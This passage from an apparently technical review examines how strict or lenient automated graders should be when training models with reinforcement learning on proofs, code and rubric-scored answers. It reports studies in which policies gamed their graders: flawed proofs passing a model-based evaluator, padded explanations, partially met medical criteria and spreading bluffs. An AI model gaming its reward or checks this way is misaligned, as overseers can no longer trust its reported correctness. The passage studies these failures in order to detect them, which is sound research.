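Experiments in program verification also favor partial credit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares two rewards for models that write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. One gives 1 to a fully verified program and 0 to anything else, while the other gives credit according to how many of the required facts the checker can prove. On repairing incomplete annotations, the two were almost equal, at 75.2% and 76.7%. On writing code, the all-or-nothing reward reached 71.0% and the graded reward 93.5%. The researchers attribute this gap to groups in which every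 attempt fails, because only the graded reward can still rank those attempts.

A persuasive explanation can't earn partial credit when an exact checker counts the proved facts, but a prose grader can still give half credit to an argument that only sounds convincing.

Gupta and Joshi cite another result, from training in which the policy's own attempts vote on the right answer. Researchers added a checker whose acceptances were right only 25–39% of the time. Using it to adjust the weight of each vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it to filter out attempts made the results worse. A weak grader may therefore provide useful evidence even when it is too unreliable to decide which attempts pass.

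### What training comparisons exist

No published study appears to have trained models to write prose proofs under several acceptance thresholds and compared the results. Researchers have varied how strict proof graders are, but they measured the graders, not models trained on the verdicts. Kong and colleagues, for example, required eight checks to agree and reported how this affected grading errors.

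The closest comparison is the time limit on checking formal proofs. Checking a proof in Lean can be slow, so developers usually set a limit and give no reward to a proof that exceeds it. Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 proofs that had run out of time after 60 seconds. With a limit of 600 seconds, Lean finished checking 797 of them and accepted 58.1% of those. A short time limit therefore acts like an overly strict grader that never accepts a flawed proof but rejects valid ones that take too long to check.

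They built a faster, more lenient source of reward. It uses every Lean verdict available after about 90 seconds, which covers about 43% of the proofs. For most of the rest, it uses predictions from two language models. The first screens out proofs that are unlikely to pass, and the second predicts what messages Lean would produce for the remaining proofs. A proof judged this way passes only if both models accept it.

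They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model for one pass through the data with three rewards, then tested it on 488 problems.

| Reward | Seconds per training step | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Lean plus predictions | 720 | 62.2% | 72.4% |

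The strictest reward, Lean with a 13-second limit, gave the worst results after training. The reward with predictions did as well as the slower Lean check when the model had one attempt and slightly better when it had 32, even though it accepted some flawed proofs. A second run with the predictions gave similar results, 62.7% with one attempt and 72.1% with 32.

This is evidence that a moderate number of false acceptances can do less harm than many false rejections. But a large share of the rewards still came from exact verdicts, which a developer training on prose proofs doesn't have. The false rejections also fell systematically on proofs that are slow to check. The main comparison used the same cutoff throughout and changed only the source of the reward, so it doesn't show which threshold is best.

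Milikic and colleagues tested other thresholds on a fixed set of proofs. Raising the first model's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.82 reduced the share of valid proofs that passed both models from 97.4% to 93.7%. Their accuracy figures imply that the false-acceptance rate fell from about 19% to 15%. J stayed at about 0.79, while precision rose from 78% to 81%. Training with the two cutoffs could still produce different policies, especially if the extra invalid proofs accepted at 0.5 share a flaw.

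*JURY-RL* (2026) supports a stricter approach, though it rewards final answers instead of proofs. It uses a majority vote to propose an answer and a formal proof to confirm it. The share of correct answers that the verifier confirmed varied widely between settings, but accuracy ended at a similar level in all of them. The researchers conclude that the high precision of the confirmations mattered most. The experiment shows that training can tolerate many unconfirmed correct answers when the confirmations are reliable. A strict grader of prose proofs may reject just as many valid proofs and still be much less reliable about those it accepts.

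### Start lenient and tighten, or the reverse?

One argument for starting with a lenient grader and making it stricter later is that a weak policy needs some successes to learn from. When the policy's success rate is 2% and each group has 16 attempts, 86% of groups contain both an accepted and a rejected proof under the lenient grader A, compared with 40% under the stricter grader B. As the policy improves, the stricter grader leaves fewer groups without an accepted proof.

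The second argument is that graders tend to become less reliable as training goes on. Milikic and colleagues tracked the share of flawed proofs that their two-model evaluator accepted, using proofs the policy was writing at each point in training. This false-acceptance rate rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 25.7% at step 125 and 28.9% at step 250. By step 250, the rate had reached 74.1% for the first model alone and 99.6% for a smaller classifier with 395 million parameters. The researchers consider this consistent with reward hacking.

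A policy can also become harder to grade without exploiting anything. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside reinforcement learning in which a verifier graded responses without reference answers. Its false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the responses became stronger.

Qu and colleagues suggest "gradually tightening rubric penalties during training" for QED-Nano, or using stricter rewards, to encourage more rigorous and polished proofs, but they have not tested this. A deduction that falls equally on every attempt has no effect under GRPO, so the tighter penalties would have to take more marks from worse proofs than from better ones. This could be useful once most proofs earn full marks and their scores no longer distinguish them.

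The cost rule leads to the opposite schedule, in which a developer starts strict and loosens the threshold as the policy improves. Suppose again that A and B are the same grader at two thresholds. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one admits another 30% of valid proofs and another 8% of flawed ones. Only 16% of these borderline proofs are valid when the policy's success rate is 5%, but 79% are valid when it is 50%. If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, the lower threshold is the better choice once the success rate exceeds 21%. If a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, the success rate must exceed 52%.

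The case for loosening the threshold assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same as the policy improves, while the case for tightening it assumes that false acceptances become more common. At a 50% success rate with very large groups, A's push is 0.400 and B's is 0.314. If the policy's new flaws raise A's false-acceptance rate from 10% to 30% but leave B's at 2%, A's push falls to 0.306, slightly below B's. Success rates and grading errors can both rise during training, so neither schedule is right in general.

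A fixed timetable may also tighten the threshold too late. Most of the increase that Milikic and colleagues measured for their two-model evaluator came between steps 25 and 125. If a developer had planned to tighten the threshold at step 200, the flawed proofs would already have earned many rewards. The policy would have moved towards proofs that the new threshold rejects, which might leave few accepted proofs to learn from. The developer might then have to return to an earlier version of the policy.

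A single timetable also sets the same threshold for every problem, although one training batch can include problems with success rates of 5% and 50%, which need different thresholds under the cost rule. It would be better to adjust the threshold according to the share of borderline proofs that experts judge valid, measured separately for hard and easy problems. If that share falls, the threshold should rise, regardless of how many training steps have passed.

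Experiments with changing rewards don't settle the question either. Bottman and Oblomkov's "generous, then cut" schedule changes the reward for a verified honest answer without changing how good a proof has to be to pass.

### Learning only from rejections

If a grader's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, a developer can train on the rejections alone. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, NOPO, which makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones.

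For each rejected attempt, NOPO compares the policy's current probability of writing it with the starting model's. Let Δ be the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, and let β be a constant, which is 0.1 in the experiments. The loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

The pressure on an attempt is strongest while the policy is at least as likely to produce it as the starting model was. The pressure fades as the attempt becomes less likely, which keeps the policy from moving ever further from the same mistakes.

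NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of attempts in the group that the grader accepted. If the grader accepted 4 of 16, each of the 12 rejected attempts gets a weight of 0.25. If it accepted none, the group has no effect. NOPO does this because penalizing a rejected attempt makes it less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it. When some attempts pass, making the rejected ones less likely should shift the policy towards those that passed, but when all fail, it might only replace one failure with another.

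Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on programming, logic puzzles and mathematics, and measured the share of problems each solved within 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 48.9% when trained with GRPO and 52.9% with NOPO. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 48.3% with GRPO and 52.1% with NOPO. For these main results, they trained and tested on the same problems, although the rewards came only from the incomplete checks. When they trained the smaller model on one set of programming problems and tested it on three others, NOPO still did better, with 29.5% against 23.3%.

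Compared with GRPO, NOPO raised the success rate over many attempts but lowered it for a single attempt. On one programming benchmark, the smaller model solved 37.2% of problems in one attempt after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO. With 512 attempts, it solved 48.5% after GRPO and 67.0% after NOPO. A developer may therefore prefer GRPO if they want one dependable proof, or NOPO if they can check many attempts.

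The mathematics test is closest to proof grading, but it used problems with final answers. The grader was the same Qwen3 model that the policy started from. Its instructions were deliberately lenient, telling it to reject a solution only if it found a specific error that changed the answer, and to ignore incomplete rigor. Between 96% and 97% of the solutions it rejected were wrong, but so were 44–46% of those it accepted. It rejected only 9–13% of wrong solutions, which left NOPO with few rejections to learn from. NOPO finished 0.9 points ahead of GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points behind with the larger one.

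For proofs, NOPO needs a threshold that makes rejections trustworthy, and a strict threshold can make them less so. When the policy's success rate is 5%, 98% of the proofs that grader B rejects are flawed, because nearly all the proofs are. At 50%, only 71% of them are flawed, so NOPO would suppress many valid proofs. With grader A, 90% of the rejected proofs would still be flawed. A developer using NOPO would therefore have more reason to loosen the threshold as the policy improved.

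NOPO also doesn't penalize a bluff that passes, so the bluff can become more common as other attempts become less likely, even though it is never directly rewarded. Accepted bluffs increase the weight on the rejected attempts in their group, including any valid proofs that the grader wrongly rejected.

### Leaving doubtful proofs undecided

A developer can also use two thresholds, accepting proofs above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one and leaving the rest undecided. If D is the penalty for leaving a proof undecided, accepting is better than leaving it undecided when q is above 1 − D ÷ C_A, and rejecting is better when q is below D ÷ C_R. With C_A = 4, C_R = 1 and D = 0.4, the grader should accept a proof when q is above 90% and reject it when q is below 40%. With the same C_A and C_R but D at 0.8 or more, leaving a proof undecided has no advantage and the ordinary single-threshold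 rule applies.

Shao and colleagues also left some proofs undecided when they labeled data for retraining DeepSeekMath-V2's grader. Their rule gives a proof a low score only if further checks confirm enough of the analyses behind that score, and a 1 only if no analysis finds a genuine fault.

Suppose the rule requires two confirmed analyses to assign a low score. Six of eight analyses give a proof 1, one gives it 0.5 and one gives it 0. If the checks dismiss both reported faults, the proof gets 1. If they confirm the analysis that gave 0, the proof stays undecided, because the confirmed fault rules out a 1 and only one analysis supports a 0.

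Shao and colleagues used no human labeling in the last two rounds of training, so they presumably discarded the undecided proofs in those rounds instead of sending them to experts. Discarding them keeps uncertain labels out of the training data, but it may also remove the proofs the grader could learn most from.

They used the grader's score directly in the policy's reward, without applying this rule. Applying it would mean leaving undecided proofs out of their group before calculating the advantages, so that the update would neither encourage nor discourage those proofs directly.

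Under the same assumptions as before, ignoring proofs that A accepts and B rejects would be a compromise between the two thresholds. With very large groups, the push is 0.124 at a 5% success rate, compared with 0.110 for A and 0.128 for B. At 50%, it is 0.342, compared with 0.400 for A and 0.314 for B. Half credit does better at both success rates when errors are random. Ignoring the borderline proofs would be more useful if most persuasive bluffs fell between the thresholds, because half credit would still reward them.

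## How can one tell that a grader is too lenient or too harsh?

The training reward rises when the policy writes more valid proofs or more flawed proofs that the grader accepts. Suppose 20% of a policy's proofs are valid, and the grader accepts 80% of valid proofs and 10% of flawed ones, so 24% of all proofs pass. If 52% pass later in training, the share of valid proofs may have risen to 60% with the grader's error rates unchanged, or it may still be 20% while the grader now accepts 45% of flawed proofs. In the idealized training that Moya and colleagues analyze, the acceptance rate never falls, however poor the grader is.

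A low reward is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a harsh grader or a hard problem. If 8% of proofs pass and none of those are flawed, the grader could be accepting 80% of valid proofs on a problem where 10% of the proofs are valid, or 40% on one where 20% are.

The shape of the reward curve sometimes hints at a problem with the grader. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that the pass rate on training problems surged around step 80, which raised suspicion and led to the discovery of gaps in the checking procedure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the gradient, which sets the size of each update, grew when the model began to fool its grader, but warns that this signal can mislead. Stronger evidence requires judgments from outside the training run.

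### A reference panel in medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should state, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader considered met. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

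Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader credited now but not at the previous check, and calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The weak grader's scores kept rising until about the end of training, but in medicine the panel's score stopped improving around step 250. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the weakly graded policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain while its training reward was still rising. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

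The share of new credit that is wrong can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the grader. Suppose the policy meets 90 more criteria between two checks, and the grader also credits 60 others by chance, so 40% of the new credit is wrong. If the policy's progress slows to 30 criteria and the chance errors continue, the share rises to 67%. The growing gap between the grader's scores and the panel's is stronger evidence of exploitation, because constant chance errors would not make the grader's scores rise while the panel's stayed flat.

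Some of the 15–28% may be the panel's own errors, since on a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its members agreed with the experts about as well as the strong grader did. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, though two larger policies trained with the weak grader in medicine showed the same rise.

They also had language models sort 53,447 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit, by cause. In 36% of them, the grader gave credit for a requirement with several parts when the answer met only some. In 35%, it treated the answer as stating something it didn't. In most of the rest, it gave credit for a related but different claim. The strong grader made the same kinds of error, but only about a seventh as many. In a proof, the first two kinds would let an omitted case or an unproved step earn marks.

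### The same measurement for proofs

A developer could repeat this measurement at regular intervals on a fixed set of problems kept out of training. Each time, the policy would write several proofs for each problem, and both the training grader and a reference grader would mark them. Among proofs the training grader accepts, the share that the reference grader rejects would indicate leniency. Among proofs it rejects, the share that the reference grader accepts would indicate harshness. To isolate credit the policy has newly received, the developer could look only at problems that had no passing proof at the previous check, or track each step of the marking scheme separately.

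The trend in the reference grader's rejection rate would be more informative than its level, because the reference grader also makes errors. The strictest grader that Kong and colleagues tested, which requires eight acceptances, rejects 20.6% of valid proofs. If it were the reference, it would reject about 21 of every 100 proofs that the training grader newly accepted, even if all were valid.

The reference should also come from a different source than the training grader. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites work by Dang and colleagues in which some systems that repeatedly revise a proof settled on a wrong solution that both the solver and the system's own grader accepted as essentially correct. *H²R* (2026), which includes proof-style questions, measures how many incorrect responses receive a high score for their reasoning. Its human auditors did not know how the automated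 judges had marked the responses, and their sample included extra cases on which the judges disagreed. Checking disagreements is a good way to find errors, but checking only disagreements would miss every error the judges share.

A better reference can't correct a bad marking scheme. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the policy trained with the strong medical grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something in the answer, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A marking scheme for proofs could have the same fault if it listed steps to credit but few errors to penalize, so experts should do some of their checks without the scheme.

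One can also compare the reward with the model's scores on tests from outside the training set. Qu and colleagues tracked QED-Nano's scores on two proof benchmarks during training, and both rose with the reward. This is reassuring as long as the benchmark grader does not share the training grader's weaknesses.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the policy was given only the question. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Nobody appears to have tried this with proofs, where giving the policy a marking scheme could reveal most of the solution.

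### Measuring a grader before training

A panel only approximates the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task whose true reward a program could compute exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination. There were only 124,416 combinations, so the program could try them all and work out which features determined the decision. An explanation scored well if it cited those features and few others.

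Before training, they measured each grader on explanations they had constructed, some accurate and others incomplete, padded or wrong. They used two measures:

- **Selection error** is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the worse response higher. It covers only pairs that differ in true quality, and a tie counts as half an error.
- **The sign of the gap** is positive if the grader's scores are higher than the true scores on average, and negative if they are lower. Arunkumar and colleagues call these graders optimistic and pessimistic.

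Suppose three proofs of one problem deserve 7, 4 and 1, and a grader gives them 6, 6 and 3. The grader tied one of the three pairs, so the selection error is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. The average gap is +1. If the grader took two more marks off every proof, the average gap would change to −1, but the selection error would stay the same and GRPO would be unaffected. Selection error is therefore more useful than the average gap for predicting how training will go.

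They then trained the model for 150 steps with each grader while the exact checker scored every response in the background. The model's true quality started at 0.731. Two figures in the last column are from two runs.

| What the grader does | Selection error | Gap | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores explanations exactly | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 |
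| Rewards citing the needed features, with no penalty for extras | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.865 |

### Padding and lost signal

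The grader that checked only whether an explanation cited enough features could not detect padding, because citing an irrelevant feature never lowered the score. In the first run, its reward reached 0.940 on 96 requests kept out of training, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from the end of training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer watching only length would have missed the problem.

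The grader that checked only the decision failed in another way: it gave nearly every explanation full reward, because nearly all of them stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the rewards in the group were equal, so the model learned nothing. True quality ended at 0.714, about where it had started, although the training reward was perfect.

### Did optimistic errors do more damage?

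Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the final true quality under the exact checker minus that under the faulty grader. In their first set of runs, it roughly followed this formula:

damage ≈ k × selection error × share of steps with unequal rewards

The constant k was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic errors did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit. The formula was fitted after these runs had finished, so it was not a prediction of their results.

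A pessimistic grader does less damage per unit, but it can still do as much in total. When a grader misread 30% of features at random, true quality ended 0.230 lower than with the exact checker, about the same loss as from padding.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of optimism from the effect of the kind of error. The pessimistic graders that did clear damage all made random errors, while the optimistic ones made systematic errors that the policy could exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend leaning towards pessimism when a developer has to choose, but none of their pessimistic graders consistently rejected a valid kind of explanation, as a harsh proof grader might reject an unusual method.

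A grader can also be too harsh on some responses and too lenient on others. The language-model reader scored the constructed explanations slightly too low, but it gave the policy's own explanations at the start of training 0.884 when the true score was 0.731. Any such test should therefore include the policy's own proofs.

### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, and varied several training settings. The grader that missed padding lowered true quality in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the loss was more than twice its standard error. Optimistic errors again did more damage per unit, with a ratio of 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the ratio remains very uncertain.

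The amount of damage did not replicate. Padding had lowered quality by an average of 0.218 in the first experiment, but lowered it by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The researchers tested several explanations, including the numerical precision of the model and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for the difference. Selection error can therefore help a developer choose between graders, but it can't predict how much a particular grader will reduce quality.

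A small pilot run with a weak model could make a grader look safer than it will be with a stronger model. In one result, the damage from padding was too small to detect when the model was weakly prepared, but the same model lost 0.087 after longer preparation.

When the researchers trained on nine real sets of access rules, the task was so easy that even the exact checker gave equal rewards in 85 of 150 steps, and no grader did measurable damage. They also tested the padding model from the first experiment on five other real sets. It had the highest overall score of any model because citing nearly everything worked well on those sets. Even an outside test can therefore fail to reveal a learned fault.

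For proofs, experts would have to supply the correct ranking. They could rank several proofs of each problem, including a valid proof by an unusual method, one that omits a key step and one padded with irrelevant lemmas. The results would not show how often the policy produces each flaw, and Lyu and colleagues found that this frequency is essential for predicting which flaw spreads. They also blocked one flaw by rule in each of four runs, and the policy exploited another flaw instead. Developers should therefore retest a grader after fixing it.

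### Why checking accepted proofs hides harshness

Experts who read only accepted proofs can measure a grader's precision, but not how often it rejects valid proofs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and a harsh grader accepts 40 of those and no flawed ones. The experts would find no errors, even though the grader rejected 60 of the 100 valid proofs, a false-rejection rate of 60%. Moya and colleagues' audits have this limitation because they cover only accepted responses.

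Even a check of rejected proofs can be misleading, because the false-rejection rate also depends on how many valid proofs the grader accepted. In this example, only 6% of the rejected proofs are valid, but the false-rejection rate could still be high.

On hard problems, a small random sample of rejected proofs may contain no valid ones, even when the grader is too harsh. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and the grader accepts 8 of them and no invalid proofs. The other 12 valid proofs are then among the 992 it rejected. Experts who read 50 rejected proofs at random would find no valid proof more than half the time.

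A second grader can narrow the search. At the error rates assumed earlier for rechecking rejected proofs, it would pick out about 60 of these 992, of which 11 are valid. Having experts check these 60 avoids rewarding them all automatically. The experts should also read a random sample of the rest, because the second grader may reject the same unusual methods as the first.

### Warning signs

| What to check | Sign of leniency | Sign of harshness | Basis |
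|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | It jumps, or rises without gains on outside tests | It stays near zero on problems the policy can sometimes solve | Evidence from Lean proofs and medical answers for leniency, and from final answers for harshness |
| Uniform groups | Every attempt passes in most groups | Every attempt fails in most groups | Evidence from access rules for leniency, and from final answers for harshness |
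| Disagreement with a stronger grader | It rejects a growing share of newly accepted proofs | It accepts many rejected proofs | Evidence from medicine and science for leniency, and from final answers for harshness |
| Expert checks of accepted proofs | Many are flawed | None | Follows from the definition of false acceptance |
| Expert checks of rejected proofs | None | Many are valid | Follows from the definition of false rejection |
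| Length | Proofs grow without becoming more correct | Proofs spell out steps that experts consider routine | Mixed evidence for leniency, inference for harshness |
| Method and style | One phrase or structure spreads through flawed proofs that pass | Valid but unusual methods disappear | Evidence from arithmetic for leniency, inference for harshness |

The acceptance rate and the number of uniform groups are easy to record, but both depend on how hard the problems are. When every proof in a group passes, the problems may simply be too easy, as they were with the real access rules. Before changing the threshold, a developer should have experts read some proofs from those groups.

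Length is the least reliable sign. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. QED-Nano's responses also became longer during training, while its benchmark scores improved. In the access-rule experiment, the padded explanations became shorter.

The evidence for harshness comes mostly from the checker that rejected correct final answers because of their form. The claim that training against a harsh proof grader makes unusual methods disappear is still an inference. To test it, experts would have to sort the policy's valid proofs, including those the grader rejected, by method at several points in training.
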